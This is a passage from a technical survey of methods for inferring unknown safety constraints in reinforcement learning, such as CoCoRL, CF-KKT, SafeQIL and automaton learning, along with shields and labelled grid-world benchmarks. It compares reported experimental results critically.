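Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in 10 by 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They randomized the positions, rewards, costs and limits and used 100 seeds. One test kept the environment and reward distribution the same, a second introduced new goals, and a third changed the dynamics by making 20% of moves random during training and none afterwards.

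| Test | CoCoRL | Imitation | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same setting** | safe | safe | unsafe |
| **New goals** | safe | safe | unsafe |
| **New dynamics** | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

The last column covers three baselines that represent the constraint through learned rewards or penalties. All three broke the limits, including one that received the demonstrators' true rewards. This fits the earlier finding that a fixed penalty cannot always enforce a limit on average cost. But the baselines applied the same learned term to every new task, so the grids provide little evidence about Kim and colleagues' method, which rescales that term.

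The imitation baseline stores the demonstrated policies and picks whichever earns the most under the new reward. In the first two tests, it performed exactly as well as CoCoRL. The reward is linear in the features, so some corner of the hull is always a best choice. Every corner is a demonstrated policy, so CoCoRL was in effect choosing among the same policies as the baseline. CoCoRL did better only when the dynamics changed. A stored policy then visits the limited cells at different rates and may exceed the limits, while CoCoRL computes a new policy that stays within the hull.

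Lindner and colleagues also simulated a car at a four-way intersection. In one test, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. CoCoRL was consistently safe and earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes the optimiser could not find a policy inside the hull, so the car stood still before the junction and earned nothing. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. The demonstrations were synthetic, and the features already included indicators for crashing and leaving the road, so the designers had supplied much of what was needed to express the constraint.

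### Why a constraint hides the reward

CoCoRL does not try to infer the demonstrators' rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows why that would be difficult. It studies the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraint and must infer the reward.

Their smallest example has one state and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 0 and the second earns 2. The constraint allows the expert to choose the second action at most 75% of the time. The expert also values randomness, as in the maximum-entropy model. It would choose the second action 88% of the time without the constraint, so with the constraint it chooses that action exactly 75% of the time.

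A learner that ignores the constraint infers that the second action is worth about 1.1 more than the first, since an unconstrained expert with that preference would also choose it 75% of the time. If the learner accounts for the constraint, it can infer only that the difference is *at least* 1.1, because a larger difference, even 100, would produce the same behaviour.

This matters when the limit changes. If the designer raises it to 90%, an agent with a difference of 1.1 still chooses the second action 75% of the time. With the true difference of 2, it does so 88% of the time, and with a difference of 5, it reaches the 90% limit. All three agents fit the original demonstrations equally well. If the learner knows neither the reward nor the constraint, the same 75% could also come from a mild preference with no limit.

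Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under their assumptions, a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to slightly different dynamics and arbitrary limits only if it matches the true reward up to an added constant. They illustrate the problem in a 36-cell grid with two rewarding cells and two restricted regions. They gave each learner the expert's exact visit frequencies, then removed the restrictions.

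The table shows how far each learner's policy then fell short of the best one, as measured by the expert's own objective.

| Cells where the learner allowed a reward | Knew the constraints | Ignored the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| **Border cells only** | almost 0 | 0.29 |
| **Any cell** | 0.0017 | 0.59 |

Knowing the constraints made a much larger difference. The almost perfect result also depended on ruling out rewards in the interior, which requires knowing roughly where the goals are.

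A learned penalty has a similar weakness, because it mixes the constraint with the expert's circumstances. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al., 2025) finds that correcting the reward is simpler than inferring a constraint, but may not keep the agent safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint itself largely avoids this problem. This is a reason to use ICRL rather than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning when the constraint must still apply after the task changes.

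### Learning from recorded violations

Dangerous exploration is another obstacle, besides unknown rewards. Neural ICRL improves its constraint by letting an agent find high-reward behaviour that the expert avoids. This exploration is safe only in a simulator. Anwar and colleagues had already suggested learning from logged data alone in settings such as plant control, where even a simulator is hard to build.

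Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, infer constraints with an algorithm called ICSDICE. It uses two fixed datasets with recorded rewards, one of expert runs and one of runs by policies that may have broken the constraint. The algorithm searches for "superior distributions", patterns of visits to states and actions that earn more than the expert does. It finds them by reweighting the recorded steps to favour reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the data. Quan and colleagues explain that every superior distribution must contain at least one forbidden step, since otherwise the expert could have earned more without breaking the constraint. ICSDICE derives its constraint from these distributions.

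In the small grid with lava, water and carpet, suppose the expert always takes the dry seven-move route, and the log contains a five-move run through the water and over the carpet. The shorter run must have broken a rule, but we cannot tell from it whether the water or the carpet is forbidden. If no recorded run goes near the lava, the log contains no direct evidence about it.

ICSDICE needs no simulator or further exploration, but it does need a record of behaviour that is both high-reward and unsafe, so unsafe behaviour must already have occurred. Burnwal and colleagues (2026) present OSIL, an offline algorithm that needs neither reward nor cost labels. It instead requires examples of undesirable runs and learns a cost model that estimates how likely a behaviour is to be undesirable.

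### Imagining violations instead

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer a constraint from safe demonstrations alone. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), combines two kinds of evidence.

The first comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a well-behaved constrained problem. Let c(s, a) be a constraint function that is positive for forbidden steps. Leaving out the terms for the dynamics, the conditions are

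∇r = λ∇c, with λ ≥ 0, c ≤ 0 and λc = 0

Here ∇r is the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and λ measures how strongly the constraint holds the expert back. If the reward could still rise, λ must be positive, so c must be zero and the expert is exactly on the boundary. For example, one simulated robot earns more by moving faster, but its demonstrator keeps to a speed limit that the learner does not know. Because the demonstrator gives up that extra reward, its speed suggests where the limit is.

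These conditions apply only to demonstrated steps, so they reveal little about the rest of the environment. CF-KKT gets its second kind of evidence from imagined behaviour:

1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive demonstrated steps and randomly change the actions in 64 different ways.
3. Predict what each changed sequence would earn, including an estimate of the reward after its last step.
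4. Keep the sequences that would earn more than the expert's own actions.
5. Train the constraint network to give the kept sequences a high average value of c, while demonstrated steps stay at or below zero.

The justification is similar to the one for superior distributions. If a sequence with higher reward were safe, the expert could have followed it and then continued safely, so an optimal expert would have done so. Zhang and colleagues prove that each kept sequence contains a violation if the expert is optimal and the predictions of states and future rewards are exact.

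Between 92% and 100% of the kept sequences contained a real violation, depending on the robot. The baseline was an existing dataset of suboptimal behaviour, not the sequences the method had rejected, so some of this accuracy may come from the large random changes to the actions rather than from selecting by reward. Multi-step predictions were clearly useful for HalfCheetah, which had a limit on running backwards. None of its kept sequences broke this limit at the first step, but 83% were in violation at the last.

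CF-KKT works without unsafe data, exploration or known dynamics, but it still needs a known, differentiable reward and a nearly optimal expert. It also requires the learned dynamics to remain accurate a short distance from the demonstrations.

### How well imagined violations work

Zhang and colleagues first tested CF-KKT in four two-dimensional mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions as the area in both divided by the area in either. The average overlap was 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also received 7,000 transitions that could include violations. For every method, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as unsafe, so the comparison tests how well a method locates the unsafe region but not how well it estimates the region's size.

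When the planner used maps learned by ICSDICE, 14% to 21% of steps were in the true unsafe region, compared with 4% to 9% for maps learned by CF-KKT. Even with the true map, the planner had violations on up to 6% of steps in three of the mazes, because the controller cut across corners.

A harder test used five simulated robots. CF-KKT learned each constraint from about 50,000 expert transitions, and ICSDICE also received 200,000 suboptimal ones. The table shows how many steps of a 1,000-step episode violated the constraint, averaged over ten seeds.

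| Robot | Forbidden behaviour | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ant** | moving forward faster than 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| **BlockedAnt** | combined speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| **BlockedHopper** | foot-joint angle beyond 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| **HalfCheetah** | going further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| **Walker** | moving forward faster than 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations on every robot and earned slightly more average reward on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper. On the others, the extra safety reduced reward somewhat. Results varied widely between seeds, and the difference on HalfCheetah could be due to chance. The rules were hard constraints, so 54 or 74 violations per episode still count as failure by the designer's standard.

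CF-KKT needed no unsafe data to learn the constraint, but Zhang and colleagues trained every robot's final policy on data that included the 200,000 suboptimal transitions, after removing those that the learned constraint flagged. They did this to match the earlier ICSDICE tests. A designer who had only safe demonstrations would need another way to train the policy, and the robot results do not show how well that would work.

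The two kinds of evidence correct each other's errors. When Zhang and colleagues used only the imagined sequences, the network ranked states well but classed every transition in the suboptimal dataset as unsafe, and the resulting policies earned very little reward. When they used only the KKT conditions, the network was too permissive on four of the five robots. Using both came closest to the true share of safe transitions.

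In another test, the researchers replaced the known reward with a neural network's estimate, and violations on HalfCheetah rose from 54 to 134 per episode. Violations fell to 51 when they also trained the estimate to match the slope of the true reward, but that training requires the true reward function. CF-KKT therefore does not solve the problem that CoCoRL addresses.

If the designer knows the form of the constraint, a simpler method may be enough. Zhang and colleagues used the full KKT conditions to estimate a single unknown number, the constraint's limit, from one expert run. In a test where the limit was −3 for both HalfCheetah and BlockedAnt, they estimated −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for BlockedAnt. They attribute the larger error to demonstrations that fitted the optimality conditions less well.

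### Staying near the demonstrations

An agent can also behave cautiously without inferring a constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) adapts Q-learning to do this. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, lowers the Q-values (estimates of long-term reward) of actions in states that do not resemble the expert demonstrations.

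A classifier estimates D(s), the probability that state s comes from the demonstrations. In effect, the agent then learns from the mixed reward

D(s) × r + (1 − D(s)) × log D(s)

where r is the task reward. If r is 1, a familiar state with D = 0.9 is worth about 0.89, while an unfamiliar one with D = 0.1 is worth about −1.97. SafeQIL also penalises any Q-value in an unfamiliar state that exceeds the value at a similar demonstrated state. This is meant to stop the agent from being drawn into unknown territory by a large reward.

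Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that neural ICRL evaluates whole runs too strictly, because one doubtful step can make the entire run look unsafe. With SafeQIL, an agent that leaves familiar states can still earn reward by returning to them.

SafeQIL uses similarity to the demonstrations as a proxy for safety instead of recovering the constraint, so it would discourage a harmless shortcut that no demonstrator used. It still observes the task reward, and because it explores while learning, it does not prevent violations during training.

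Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 violation-free human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks. They compared SafeQIL with several methods, including VICRL (a version of ICRL that infers a probability distribution over constraints) and an imitation method based on GAIL. Each cell in the table shows average reward, then average safety cost.

| Task | Human | No constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation |
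|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach goals among hazards** | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 |
| **Circle within boundaries** | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 |
| **Press buttons** | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 |
| **Push a box** | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 93% across the four tasks compared with the unconstrained agent, but VICRL had a lower average cost on three of them. Papadopoulos and Vouros prefer SafeQIL on the button task because VICRL's reward collapsed, but SafeQIL's reward was also negative there and on the box task. Its results on those two tasks are closer to failing with less harm than to succeeding safely. Each result comes from only three seeds.

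On the first task, removing SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the average cost from 34 to 45, which suggests that the penalty matters. Removing the cap on Q-values lowered the cost from 34 to 29, although the results varied more between seeds, so the evidence that the cap improves safety is weak.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to as many as 320 on two of the tasks, nearly every method performed worse. They suspect that the human demonstrator's style changed over several days of recording, so that the data contained conflicting actions for similar situations. They did not test this explanation, but they suggest that giving the agent a memory of its run so far might help it tell the styles apart.

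## Learning rules about the order of events

An agent also needs a memory of its run if the constraint depends on what happened earlier. For example, a robot may have the rule "do not charge while wet", where water wets it and a carpet dries it. Visiting the water, the carpet and then the charger is safe, but going straight from the water to the charger is not. A list of forbidden cells cannot express this rule, because the safe run visits every cell that the unsafe run does, so any ban that rules out the unsafe run also rules out the safe one.

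The agent could base each decision on its whole history instead of its current cell, but *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* points out that the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With four possible moves, there are about a million ten-step sequences. The charging rule depends on only two facts about the past: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has ever charged while wet.

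### The rule as an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and label. The automaton below represents the charging rule and starts in the state "dry". Three states are enough, because whether the robot is wet no longer matters once it has broken the rule.

| Current state | No label | Water | Carpet | Charger |
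|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | dry | wet | dry | dry |
| **Wet** | wet | wet | dry | violated |
| **Violated** | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The trace (water, carpet, charge) takes the automaton from dry to wet and back to dry, where it stays. The trace (water, charge) takes it from dry to wet to violated.

Goodall and Belardinelli call a rule of this kind a regular safety property. Every run that breaks it starts with a "bad prefix", a sequence of events that no later behaviour can correct, and a finite automaton can recognise all the bad prefixes. "Charge eventually" is not a safety property, because a robot that has not charged yet could still do so.

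Rules about timing need automata with more states. Goodall and Belardinelli give two examples from the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. A rule against running out of oxygen, getting hit or surfacing without a diver needed 5 states. A rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver needed 31, because the automaton has to count the steps.

### Turning the rule back into forbidden states

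In the small grid with lava, water and carpet, suppose the goal at A4 is a charger and the agent is at B4, just below it. If the agent is dry, it can move up and charge. If it got to B4 by wading through B2 and going around through row C, it is still wet, and moving up breaks the rule. A policy that depends only on the agent's cell has to treat both situations the same way.

The solution is to pair each cell with a state of the automaton. The 12 cells and 3 automaton states give 36 pairs, which are the states of a new environment called the product MDP. Moving up from (B4, dry) leads to (A4, dry), while moving up from (B4, wet) leads to (A4, violated). The agent only has to avoid the pairs that contain "violated", so the rule about order becomes a list of forbidden states.

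Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of following the rule equals one minus the probability of ever reaching one of those pairs. Methods designed for forbidden cells therefore also work in the product. These include their own shield, which they tested in labelled grids such as Bridge Crossing and Colour Bomb. But building the product requires the automaton, so an agent that doesn't know the rule has to learn the automaton first.

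### Fitting a formula to labelled runs

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about numbers that change over time, such as a robot's speed. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until". STL also assigns each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run follows the rule and negative if it breaks the rule. For "always keep the speed below 3.2", the robustness is 3.2 minus the run's highest speed, so a run that peaks at 3.3 has a robustness of −0.1.

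In an STL template, the designer fixes the form of the rule and leaves the numbers open. A template about order might be

(distance to charger > θ₁) until (distance to carpet < θ₂)

The learner then only has to find θ₁ and θ₂. This is much easier than finding a whole formula, but the template may be wrong. This template requires even a dry robot to visit the carpet before charging, so no values of θ₁ and θ₂ can make it mean "do not charge while wet".

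Lunet Yifru and Ali Baheri, in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, fit a template while they train a policy. They start with 10 safe and 10 unsafe runs, then repeat four steps:

1. Search for the parameters with the lowest misclassification rate, which is the average of the share of safe runs that break the formula and the share of unsafe runs that satisfy it.
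2. Train a policy with a cost of 1 for each state that breaks the formula and a cost limit of zero.
3. Record 50 runs of this policy and obtain a verdict on each.
4. Stop if enough of them are safe. Otherwise, add them to the data.

They tested the method on three simulated robot tasks. Two baselines used the same kind of training, one with no constraint and one with the true formula. The last three columns show average reward, then violations per episode, over three seeds.

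| Task | Unknown parameters | Misclassification rate | No constraint | Learned formula | True formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Circle between two boundaries** | 2 | 2.5% | 111 / 390 | 57 / 8.4 | 55 / 1.4 |
| **Reach goals among eight hazards** | 16 | 5.3% | 28 / 49 | 17 / 24 | 12 / 4.9 |
| **Run below a speed limit** | 1 | 0% | 10,371 / 958 | 2,115 / 0.6 | 2,676 / 1.7 |

The 16 parameters are the coordinates of the eight hazards. The template already contained their number, their circular shape and their radius of 0.4.

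Yifru and Baheri conclude that their agents closely match those that knew the true formula. That conclusion is reasonable for the speed limit, but among the hazards their agent had half as many violations as the unconstrained agent and five times as many as the agent with the true formula. They also stopped training on this task once 75% of the runs were safe, whereas the threshold for the other tasks was 90%. One learned hazard was about 0.6 away from its true position, so the learned circle did not cover the real hazard's centre.

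The learned formula can also be wrong even when the misclassification rate is zero. The learned speed limit was 3.35 and the true one was 3.21, so a run that peaks at 3.3 breaks the true rule but satisfies the learned one. The rate was zero because the test data contained no such run.

A more basic limitation is that none of the three rules concerns the order of events. Each has the form "always avoid this", where "this" is a position or speed at a single moment, so a list of forbidden positions and speeds would have worked equally well. A template with "until" would also require changing step 2, which computes the cost from the current state alone.

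### Learning the form of the rule

*Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023) presents an earlier method that learns the template as well as its parameters. A genetic algorithm starts with random formulas, discards the half that are worst at separating safe runs from unsafe ones, then alters and combines the rest. Q-learning trains a policy to maximise the robustness of the best formula. The new runs are then labelled safe or unsafe and added to the data.

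In the tests, an agent had to reach a goal in a grid under a time constraint, without knowing the goal's location or the time allowed. The process began with 1,000 labeled random traces. On a 6 by 6 grid, the share of unsafe runs fell from 73% in the first batch to 1% in the last, and the final misclassification rate was 2%. On a 10 by 10 grid, the share fell from 91% to 11%, with a misclassification rate of 6%.

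These tests do involve timing, but a run counted as safe only if it also reached the goal, so much of the improvement may come from learning where the goal was. Yifru and Baheri also offer a proof that the process converges, but it does not cover the algorithm they tested. The proof assumes that each formula is scored by the policy's reward, while the algorithm scores each formula by how well it separates the labelled runs.

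*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns the form of the rule from demonstrations instead of verdicts. It adapts the game between a constraint player and a policy player that Kim and colleagues used for forbidden states. The constraint player is a genetic algorithm that searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that rules out as many of the agent's runs as possible, with a penalty for long formulas. The policy player then maximises reward under that formula in the product of the environment and the formula's automaton. In the charging example, an agent that charges immediately after wading would get more reward than the expert, and "do not charge while wet" would be one of the formulas that distinguish its runs from the expert's.

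In four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, ILCL violated the true constraints less than earlier methods and earned about as much reward as the expert. Cho and colleagues also transferred a learned rule to a real robot, which had to keep a peg in contact with a hole while inserting it. This test is better evidence about temporal rules than the three "always avoid" tasks. Each basic condition in an ILCL formula can only compare one state variable with a constant. ILCL can therefore express "x is below 2", but it can only approximate a circular hazard unless the distance to the hazard is itself a state variable.

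*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) trains a safety model on labelled stretches of behaviour instead of using a logical formula. This removes the assumption about the rule's form, but leaves the designer with no formula to check.

### Learning an automaton from demonstrations

Watanabe and colleagues learn the automaton directly. They first arrange the demonstrated traces in a tree, where traces that begin the same way share a branch. The algorithm then merges pairs of nodes whose continuations are similar enough, which turns the tree into a compact automaton. The parameter α controls how readily it merges them. The automaton also records how often the demonstrators took each branch, as a measure of their preferences.

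In an underwater task, a robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order while avoiding coral. From 1,000 traces of this task, the algorithm recovered the exact structure of the true automaton and estimated its probabilities to within 0.02.

A second test used the five demonstrations of the charging task from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. With α = 0.4, the automaton required the robot to reach a charger, crossing the carpet first if it had got wet. It also required the robot to go straight from the carpet to the charger, because every demonstration that used the carpet happened to do so. With α = 4, the automaton was smaller and required only that the robot reach a charger.

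The automaton for the charging rule shows how merging can lose a constraint. If the algorithm merges the "dry" and "wet" states, the merged state has to permit charging, because the demonstrators charged when dry. The new automaton still accepts every demonstration, but it also accepts the unsafe sequence "water, charge". No demonstration can expose this mistake, because all of them are safe. A preference for small automata favours permitting behaviour that the expert never showed, whereas the likelihood in inverse constrained reinforcement learning favours forbidding it.

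Watanabe and colleagues prevent the mistake by supplying a safety formula. It forbids lava and, for ten steps after the robot leaves water, forbids charging unless the robot has reached the carpet. They compare two ways of using it. In post-processing, they learn the automaton and then remove every trace that breaks the formula. With α = 4, this produced an automaton with 13 states and distorted the learned preferences. In pre-processing, they mark each node of the tree with the matching state of the safety automaton and merge only nodes with the same mark, so "dry" and "wet" stay separate. The resulting automaton was small, and its average error in the probabilities was about 22 times lower.

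They prove that neither version ever accepts a trace that breaks the formula. But the designer had to write that formula, so in this test the demonstrations taught the robot its task and preferences, not its constraint. The automaton learned with α = 0.4 did contain the constraint, but Watanabe and colleagues say that how to choose α is an open problem, and a designer who does not know the rule cannot check whether the automaton learned with a given α still contains it.

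*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* instead searches a fixed pool of formulas. It scores each formula by comparing how often the demonstrators satisfy it with how often a robot making random moves would. If all N demonstrations satisfy a formula and a random run does so with probability p, the score is (1/p)ᴺ. Suppose 1.2% of random runs reach a charger without touching lava, and 1% do that and also avoid charging while wet. With five demonstrations that satisfy both formulas, the stricter one scores 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as high.

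A stricter formula always scores higher if every demonstration satisfies it, so the result depends heavily on which formulas are in the pool. Watanabe and colleagues explain that the false rule about going straight to the charger could not arise because the formulas in this pool could not refer to the next step. The same restriction would rule out the correct answer if the true constraint were about the next step. The search also took 95 seconds, while merging took less than 0.01 seconds.

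*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) addresses the lack of unsafe examples. It searches for a path that would make the demonstrations less surprising if it were relabelled from allowed to forbidden, or the reverse. It then passes the relabelled path to an algorithm that learns from labelled examples. For instance, an expert's detour over the carpet is surprising if charging straight after touching water is allowed, but less so if it is forbidden.

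### Shields that learn the dynamics

Some shielding methods also learn a model from traces, but the model describes the environment, and the designer supplies the rule. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, merge the nodes of a tree much as Watanabe and colleagues do, but the result is an MDP that predicts where the agent may slip. The rule is "never enter a pit", and the labels include whether there is a pit in a neighbouring cell. After every 1,000 episodes, they learn a new model and build a new shield, which blocks actions that are too likely to lead into a pit within two steps. During training, they assume that an action with unknown effects leaves the agent as safe as before, so the agent has to fall into some pits before the shield can help.

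They tested the shield in 24 slippery grids. In the smallest zigzag grids, it made almost no difference. In a medium-sized zigzag grid, agents without a shield took about twice as long to start reaching the goal as agents with one, and in the two largest, agents without a shield never reached the goal consistently within 30,000 episodes. In grids with slippery shortcuts, the shield had little effect at any size, possibly because the pits were further from the best paths.

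*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that is given more information at the start. The designer supplies the set of safe states and every possible transition, and the agent learns only the probabilities. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. Without a shield, 40% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With the default shield, which looks 100 steps ahead, none were, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. A shield that looked only 75 steps ahead allowed the risky road, and 40% of episodes were unsafe again.

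The default shield did not help in every task. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with it and 7.3% without it. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the shield can keep an agent on a familiar but imperfect route when a safer one remains unexplored.

Learning the dynamics can still take many trials when the rule is known. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a guarantee for the version of their shield that estimates the transition probabilities, provided the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of tries grows with (H/ε)², where H is how far the shield looks ahead and ε is the tolerated error in the predicted risk. With H = 10 and ε = 0.01, this factor alone is a million. The automaton does not increase the number of state-action pairs the agent must try, because the designer has supplied its transitions.

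### How many runs a learner needs

The number of labelled runs depends partly on how much the designer has already fixed. Based on the reported averages, Yifru and Baheri's template method used about 320 labelled runs for the speed limit, 470 for the two boundaries and 870 for the eight hazards. A script labelled the runs.

What happens in the runs matters at least as much as how many there are. The table shows four rules a learner might consider in the charging task.

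| Possible rule | Charge | Water, carpet, charge | Water, carpet, plain, charge | Water, charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do not charge while wet** | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| **Always visit the carpet before charging** | forbidden | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| **If wet, go to the carpet and then straight to the charger** | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| **Charge by any route** | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

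A hundred demonstrations in which the robot gets wet, crosses the carpet and then charges are consistent with all four rules. One demonstration in which the robot charges without getting wet shows that the carpet is not always necessary. Another in which it crosses a plain cell after the carpet shows that it need not go straight to the charger. But no safe demonstration contradicts "charge by any route". To reject that rule, the learner needs either an example, labeled unsafe, of the robot getting wet and then charging without crossing the carpet, or a known reward that is lower when the robot detours over the carpet. Otherwise the designer has to supply the distinction, as Watanabe and colleagues did.

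### When a proposition is missing

All of these methods fail if the labels omit something that the rule depends on. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states that the labels for a reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards, must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the run is over. For a safety rule, the labels must preserve enough to determine whether the run was safe.

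Suppose the labelling function in the charging task leaves out the carpet. A robot that wades, dries itself on the carpet and charges then has the trace {water} ∅ {charge}, and so does a robot that wades, crosses a plain cell and charges while still wet. The first run is safe and the second is not, so no automaton that uses only these labels can classify both correctly. If 60 of 100 runs with this trace were safe, the best such automaton would misclassify the other 40.

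With verdicts, the learner can at least detect the problem, because identical traces receive different labels, though it might mistake the contradiction for evaluator error. With demonstrations, it gets no such warning. Every expert who gets wet uses the carpet before charging, but the traces show only wading and then charging, so the learner would reasonably conclude that charging while wet is allowed.

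A proposition that the agent knows about but cannot observe reliably is easier to handle. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), the agent keeps a probability that each proposition is true in each state and uses these beliefs to estimate the labelling function. This could help a robot that is unsure which cells are carpet, as long as it already has a proposition for carpet.

According to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), much of the literature assumes that both the temporal rule and the propositions are available, and many methods that relax one assumption still rely on the other. The paper's method therefore learns the automaton from raw observations, which can include images. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* likewise treats both the labels and the machine as unknown. Such methods could in principle discover that the carpet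 matters, but both papers concern the structure of tasks. To learn a safety rule, the agent would also need examples of runs that were safe or unsafe depending on whether it had dried off.

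## Grid worlds with labelled cells

Many experiments in this field use grid worlds, which are environments made of square cells. Small details of a grid determine what a good score means. An agent that avoids lava may have worked out a hidden rule, been given the rule in advance, or learned that lava reduces its reward.

### Building a labelled grid

MASA-Safe-RL (MASA) is an open-source library of environments and safety constraints. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) present it in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* as the work of their lab at Imperial College London. *Colour Grid World*, one of its simplest grids, shows the choices a designer has to make.

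| Choice | In Colour Grid World |
|---|---|
| **Layout** | 9 by 9 cells, with the start and the goal in opposite corners |
| **Slip probability** | 0.1 |
| **Labels** | start, goal, blue, green and purple, on one cell each |
| **Safety rule** | stay off the blue cell |
| **Reward** | 1 for reaching the goal |
| **What the agent observes** | the number of its cell, from 0 to 80 |

The slip probability is the chance that the agent takes an action other than the one it chose. In MASA, the agent can move in four directions or stay put, and a slip picks one of the other four actions at random. With a slip probability of 0.1, each of those four has a probability of 0.025. An agent walking past an unsafe cell therefore has a 2.5% chance of slipping into it at each step, and a nearly 10% chance over four such steps. No policy can guarantee safety on such a grid, so tests usually set a target such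 as keeping 95% of episodes safe.

If an expert slips onto a forbidden cell, the demonstration makes the cell seem permitted, and the greedy algorithm by Scobee and Sastry would never forbid it.

MASA's *Labels, Costs, and Infos* explains that the library separates the labelling function from the cost function, which determines which labels count as unsafe. A designer can therefore change the safety rule by replacing one short function, leaving the map, movement and labels as they are.

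### Scoring against the true rule

Since the designer wrote the cost function, anyone can compare a learned constraint with the true one cell by cell. Suppose the true rule in the small grid with lava, water and carpet forbids the lava at A2 and the water at B2. A learner that forbids A2 and the carpet at B3 has found one of the two forbidden cells, and one of its two bans is wrong.

This kind of scoring can reveal errors that don't show up in the agent's behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a 6 by 6 grid with hidden water constraints and two experts, one of whom prefers grass and the other rock. The algorithm recovered the true constraints but also inferred false constraints on some cells that neither expert had visited. An agent that follows the experts' routes would never enter those cells, so its violation rate would be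 zero despite the error.

A grid is also small enough for a computer to find the best safe policy. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate β(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe cell from cell s. It is 1 for an unsafe cell, and for any other cell it satisfies

β(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

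The computer starts with β = 0 in every safe cell and applies the equation repeatedly, which raises the values towards the solution. If the solution gives β = 0.02 in the agent's starting cell, even an agent that understands the rule perfectly will break it in at least 2% of its episodes. For a rule about the order of events, the same calculation finds β for each pair of a cell and an automaton state. A 15 by 15 grid with a 22-state automaton has 4,950 pairs, which is still a small computation.

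Labels also allow an agent to generalise, because one bad experience with lava is evidence about every lava cell. In a synthetic 20 by 20 grid, Murali and colleagues gave each cell a random safety value and no label, so the agent could use a reading at one cell to learn only about cells nearby.

### The hidden score in AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the suite of grid worlds that EPO-Safe later used. Each grid has at most 10 by 10 cells, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In several of the grids, the agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses one point per step.

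Leike and colleagues call the hidden score the performance function, R*. An environment is a robustness problem if R* equals the visible reward, R, and a specification problem if the two differ. In the side-effects grid, for example, R* deducts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, while R deducts nothing for either.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the specification problems may seem unfair, because the agent is judged on a function that it does not observe. They wanted algorithms with generally safe tendencies, such as avoiding irreversible actions, that would work without evidence about the particular rule. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* summarises tests in which two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, took irreversible actions in the side-effects grid. The grid gave the algorithms no evidence of the rule, so the result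 does not measure their ability to learn constraints. The suite tests constraint learning only if someone adds a source of evidence, such as the danger warnings in EPO-Safe.

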